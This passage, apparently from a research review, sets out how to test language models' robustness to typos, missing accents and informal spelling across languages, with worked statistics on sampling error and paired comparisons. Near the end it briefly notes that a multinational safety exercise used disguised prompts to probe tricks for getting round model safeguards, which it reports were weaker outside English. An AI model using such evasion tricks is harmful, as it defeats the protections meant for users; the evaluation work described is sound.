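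Schmidtová and colleagues found that models given a faulty instruction often scored lower because they added explanations, repeated the source or answered in the wrong language, rather than because the translation itself was worse. A person could often pick out the translation from such an answer, but the extra text lowers its score on automatic metrics. GPT-4o-mini's lower scores more often reflected a worse translation. Some models produced valid translations even when the instruction was illegible to a human, probably because the source text and the language names made the task obvious.

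Errors in the instruction are therefore a different problem from errors in the source. A model can ignore a misspelt "translate" if it recognises the task, but it needs the source text to know what to write. These experiments did not test noisy source text, so they cannot show whether the two kinds of error make each other worse. They also used only English instructions, and the same number of mistakes in a Bengali instruction may reduce translation quality more.

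## How to test robustness in many languages

Many of the conflicts between experimental results come from how researchers chose languages, added errors to the text and reported losses in performance. In a good test, researchers settle these choices before the first run.

### Languages and test items

The test should include some languages with very little training text, because results for Hindi or Bengali may not carry over to Twi or Tashlhiyt. Languages with similar amounts of training text should also differ in script. English, Russian, Yorùbá and Bengali would be a reasonable minimum, since Yorùbá has little data but uses the Latin script, while Russian has plenty of data but uses Cyrillic.

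Test items exist for far more languages than most noise studies use. Belebele, for example, covers 122 language varieties, and using the same task for every language keeps the averages comparable. Adding typos with MulTypo requires someone to enter the keyboard layout and typing conventions for each language it does not yet support.

Most of these items are translations. A study by Cohere and Google, described in Slator's *What AI Translation Can Do to Improve Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, recommends prompts originally written in the target language, because flaws in translated prompts can distort results. But translated items let researchers ask the same questions in every language. A thorough test would use translations to compare languages, and would also use text originally written in each language to check that the results hold for what people write.

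### Noise that people produce

Simulating keyboard errors in the same way for every language helps to show in which languages models are more fragile. To measure how much output quality users of a language lose, researchers need the errors and spellings those users produce, such as Hindi in Latin letters, Twi without its special letters, or touchscreen slips. The best source is a sample of real messages corrected by native speakers. If no such sample is available, native speakers can write typical variants themselves.

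Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) built a robustness test for French in *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*. They removed apostrophes ("jai" for "j'ai") or accents ("ecole" for "école"), or replaced letters with neighbours on the French AZERTY keyboard. They made one kind of change to each of 4,200 questions from seven tasks, at a low and a high level, and tested six Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models on 3,360 of the questions.

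The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B at the high level, calculated from its published scores.

| Change | Words changed | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Missing apostrophes | 5.1% | 0.7 |
| Missing accents | 10.0% | 0.6 |
| Keyboard errors | 10.1% | 4.0 |

The average loss is 1.8 points, which does not represent any of the three kinds of noise well. Missing accents did little harm here, but they could do much more in Yorùbá, where accents mark tone and distinguish many words. Researchers should therefore report results for each kind of noise separately.

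### Meaning, dose and clean score

Someone who reads the language should check that the altered items still have the same answers. Yu and colleagues excluded changes such as "d'eux" (of them) to "deux" (two), and kept the accent on "où" (where) because "ou" means "or". Reviewers then read a random sample of 210 questions and some doubtful cases, and the researchers replaced only four questions. Excluding such changes preserves the answers but makes the noise milder than in real French text, since people who omit accents also omit them from "où".

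The same setting can produce different amounts of noise in different languages, so researchers should record how many errors the program inserted per word and per item. Making the noisier version of each item by adding errors to the milder one, as Yu and colleagues did, also helps. If accuracy then falls between the two levels, the added errors caused the drop, not a different choice of words to corrupt.

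The drop is hard to interpret when the clean score is low. On 250 questions with four options, a model that guesses every answer will score 30% or more about one time in 25, so a model with a clean score of 30% may just be guessing. Researchers can set a minimum clean score in advance, such as 45%, which is 20 points above guessing. If a model scores below the minimum in a language, the report should say that the model could not do the task in that language. For the other languages, the chance-corrected drop allows a fairer comparison.

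### Results for each language and direction

An average over languages can hide a large loss in one of them. The figures in this example are invented and assume a test with four answer options.

| Language | Clean score | Noisy score | Absolute drop | Chance-corrected drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 86 | 85 | 1 | 2% |
| Spanish | 83 | 82 | 1 | 2% |
| German | 82 | 80 | 2 | 4% |
| French | 82 | 81 | 1 | 2% |
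| Hindi | 72 | 69 | 3 | 6% |
| Yorùbá | 60 | 44 | 16 | 46% |
| Average score | 77.5 | 73.5 | 4 | 8% |

This model loses almost half of its margin over guessing in Yorùbá, but its average drop is only 4 points, the same as for a model that lost exactly 4 points in every language. Weighting by the number of users makes the loss even harder to see. If 2% of users write in Yorùbá and the rest are spread evenly over the other five languages, the average drop is only 1.9 points. Reports should therefore include the full table and the largest loss with any average.

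Researchers should also report translation results separately for each direction. Including language pairs without English can help show whether the source or the target language causes a difference in robustness.

### Sampling error

A model's score depends partly on which questions happen to be in the test. The standard error measures how much the score would typically vary between random sets of similar questions:

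standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the accuracy and n the number of questions. The observed score is within two standard errors of the true accuracy about 95% of the time. These are the values at 50% accuracy, where the error is largest:

| Questions | Standard error (points) | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 6.5 | 37% to 63% |
| 250 | 3.2 | 44% to 56% |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 47% to 53% |

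In the MulTypo experiments, AIME had at most 60 problems per language and MGSM at most 250, so a gap of 5 points between two languages on either test could easily be due to chance. According to the Slator article, many multilingual evaluations use fewer than 500 prompts per language and rarely test for statistical significance.

Averages over several tasks and models are more reliable. However, models often fail on the same questions, so testing three models is less informative than tripling the number of questions. Zhao and colleagues published average scores for each language without margins of error. The large losses in Hindi and Bengali are probably real, but Gemma's losses of 0.8 points in German and 1.5 in French are too close to rank the two languages.

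Comparing many languages also makes false positives more likely. Twelve languages form 66 pairs, so even if all were equally robust, about three pairs would appear to differ at the usual 5% threshold. Researchers can use a stricter threshold or decide beforehand which few comparisons matter.

The placement of errors is also random. An error in a key word can make an item much harder than the same error elsewhere would, so it is better to make several noisy versions of each item and average the results. Versions of the same item do not count as separate items in the standard error calculation.

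### Comparing the same items in pairs

The clean and noisy versions of a test should contain the same items, and the analysis should compare them item by item. Some items are much harder than others, so using different items in the two versions would add differences in difficulty to the measured drop in accuracy. With matched items, only those that the model gets right in one version and wrong in the other affect the result.

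The largest Gemma model in the French study shows how much this helps. Of its 3,360 answers, 90 went from right to wrong at the high level and 69 from wrong to right, a net loss of 21 answers or 0.63 points. If b answers become wrong and c become right, then

standard error of the drop = √(b + c − (b − c)² ÷ n) ÷ n

This gives a standard error of about 0.4 points. Two separate sets of 3,360 questions would give a standard error of about 1.0 point, and matching the paired test's precision would take roughly seven times as many questions.

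Yu and colleagues calculated their margins of error by repeatedly drawing random samples from the matched results. They kept questions about the same passage together, because a model that misreads a passage may get several of them wrong. For the largest Gemma model, the 95% range for the change in accuracy ran from a loss of 1.36 points to a gain of 0.09, so even this large test could not rule out no change. After they adjusted for the number of comparisons, the loss was statistically significant in only two of the six models.

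Comparing the drops in two languages takes still more data. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model answers 250 questions in each language:

| | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Drop (points) | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language A | 20 | 10 | 4 | 2.2 |
| Language B | 30 | 10 | 8 | 2.5 |

The drop is twice as large in B, but the difference of 4 points has a standard error of about 3.3 if the two results are independent. The 95% range runs from −2.5 to 10.5 points, so the true drop could be larger in A. With 1,000 questions and the same rates of change, the range would be about 0.8 to 7.2 points, just enough to conclude that B loses more. If the questions are translations of each other, researchers can also match them across languages, which may reduce the standard error.

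### Answers that change without changing the score

In the same test, 5.36% of the largest Gemma model's answers changed, but its accuracy fell by only 0.63 points. Changes from wrong to right offset most of the changes from right to wrong, and some answers changed from one wrong option to another. In the smallest Gemma model, 11.52% of answers changed and accuracy fell by 1.34 points. A user who repeats a question with a typo may therefore get a different answer more often than they would expect from the drop in accuracy.

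Otmakhova and colleagues measure the share of items where a change to the question turns a correct answer wrong or a wrong answer correct. The largest Gemma model's score would be 4.73%. Wrong answers that become correct count as failures too, because they show that the result depended on how the question was written. The score misses changes from one wrong answer to another, so the total share of changed answers is worth reporting as well.

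Some models choose their words partly at random, so their answers can change even when the input does not. Running the clean version twice shows how often this happens. Yu and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing the probabilities the models gave each answer option instead of having them write a reply.

Measuring probabilities also makes it possible to detect damage before an answer changes. Qwen3-32B lost 0.7 points of accuracy at the high noise level, but its average probability for the correct option fell by 1.5 points. Answers changed from right to wrong mostly where the model had been undecided. In five of the six models, 83% to 94% of these changes came from the quarter of correctly answered questions where the top two options had been closest in probability.

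Net scores can mislead in the same way when developers try to repair the input. Yu and colleagues ran the French text through a spelling checker before giving it to the models. At the high level, this raised every model's accuracy by 0.2 to 0.9 points. But for the middle-sized Gemma model, the checker corrected 87 answers and made 80 others wrong. If a product includes a spelling checker, the test should include it too, particularly in languages where such tools are poor.

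### Translations with added text or in the wrong language

Models can lower their translation scores by adding explanations or replying in the wrong language, even when the prompt has no inserted typing errors. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *TransClean*, measured how often these faults occur without inserted errors by giving 12 models 66,000 sentences from 22 language pairs and varying the wording of the request. The table gives the share of outputs with either fault for four of the models.

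| Model | "Translate" | "Translate and only output the target text" |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 99.7% | 3.2% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 69.5% | 7.1% |
| Qwen 2.5, 32 billion | 28.1% | 9.1% |
| Qwen3, 30 billion | 3.3% | 3.3% |

The figures are estimates because the detector can miss faults or raise false alarms. It looked for English phrases typical of explanations and used a program to identify the language. Most models stayed near 3% even with the stricter request, so some of those cases may have been false alarms. But the large differences between the two requests are clear, so a robustness test should ask for the translation alone.

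Even then, typing errors could make such faults more common. Suppose a model's sound translations score 30 points on average and its faulty outputs score zero. If noise raises the share of faulty outputs from 3% to 13%, the model's average score falls from 29.1 to 26.1, even if it interprets every noisy sentence correctly. Reporting the share of faulty outputs alongside the score would show the cause.

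Removing the extra text automatically is harder than detecting it. The best of the three methods that Qian and Scherrer tested recovered the exact translation from 52% of real faulty outputs. Another reworded about 40% of translations that had no fault. If researchers exclude a faulty output, they should remove both the clean and the noisy version of the item so that both scores cover the same sentences.

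### What tests in English can support

A test in English can show that a model fails on misspelt text, and it is an easy way to compare kinds of noise or try out a repair. It may also reveal faults that affect every language, such as a system that rejects any request it cannot parse. But good results in English are weak evidence of robustness in other languages, as Gemma's losses in Bengali show.

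A developer who tests only in English may choose the wrong model for users of other languages. In the MulTypo experiments, OLMo had a smaller chance-corrected drop than Qwen in English but larger drops in German and Hindi. English is not reliably the worst or best case either, since some older models lost more in English than in Hindi. English tests also cannot replace tests of noise that is rare in English, such as missing tone marks or a change of script.

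Robustness to typing errors is only one part of robustness. In their English tests, Otmakhova and colleagues found that changes that kept the text fluent, such as a different sentence structure or a more casual style, generally did more harm than letter errors. Researchers who base a claim on an English typo test should state the language and the kind and amount of noise.

### Official multilingual tests

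AI safety institutes have begun to test models in many languages, but apparently not with typing errors. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest published exercise of this kind. Government bodies from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom tested whether two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, respond safely to harmful requests. They used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts and covered ten languages, including Telugu, Farsi and Swahili.

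Vij and colleagues found that safeguards were generally slightly weaker outside English, but they did not test the effect of typing errors, missing accents or informal spelling. Some prompts contained deliberately disguised text to test tricks for getting around a model's rules, which is different from the mistakes of ordinary users. The main results came from a single run per language, and the researchers recommend multiple runs in future.

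The same network of institutes completed its first guidance for outside evaluators in July 2026. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the guidance's four topics: choosing objectives and benchmarks, making evaluations comparable, getting the best performance from a model, and running tests and tracking results. The list does not mention noisy input. Most multilingual safety benchmarks also cover only 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages, according to *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group.

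The institutes could add noise to their existing tests at moderate cost, since they already have translated prompts and native speakers who could write realistic variants. They would still need people to judge many of the replies. In the ten-language exercise, a language model grading the replies disagreed with human annotators in 18.9% of Japanese cases and 15.0% of Telugu cases. Grading this unreliable could by itself produce a difference of a few points between clean and noisy prompts.
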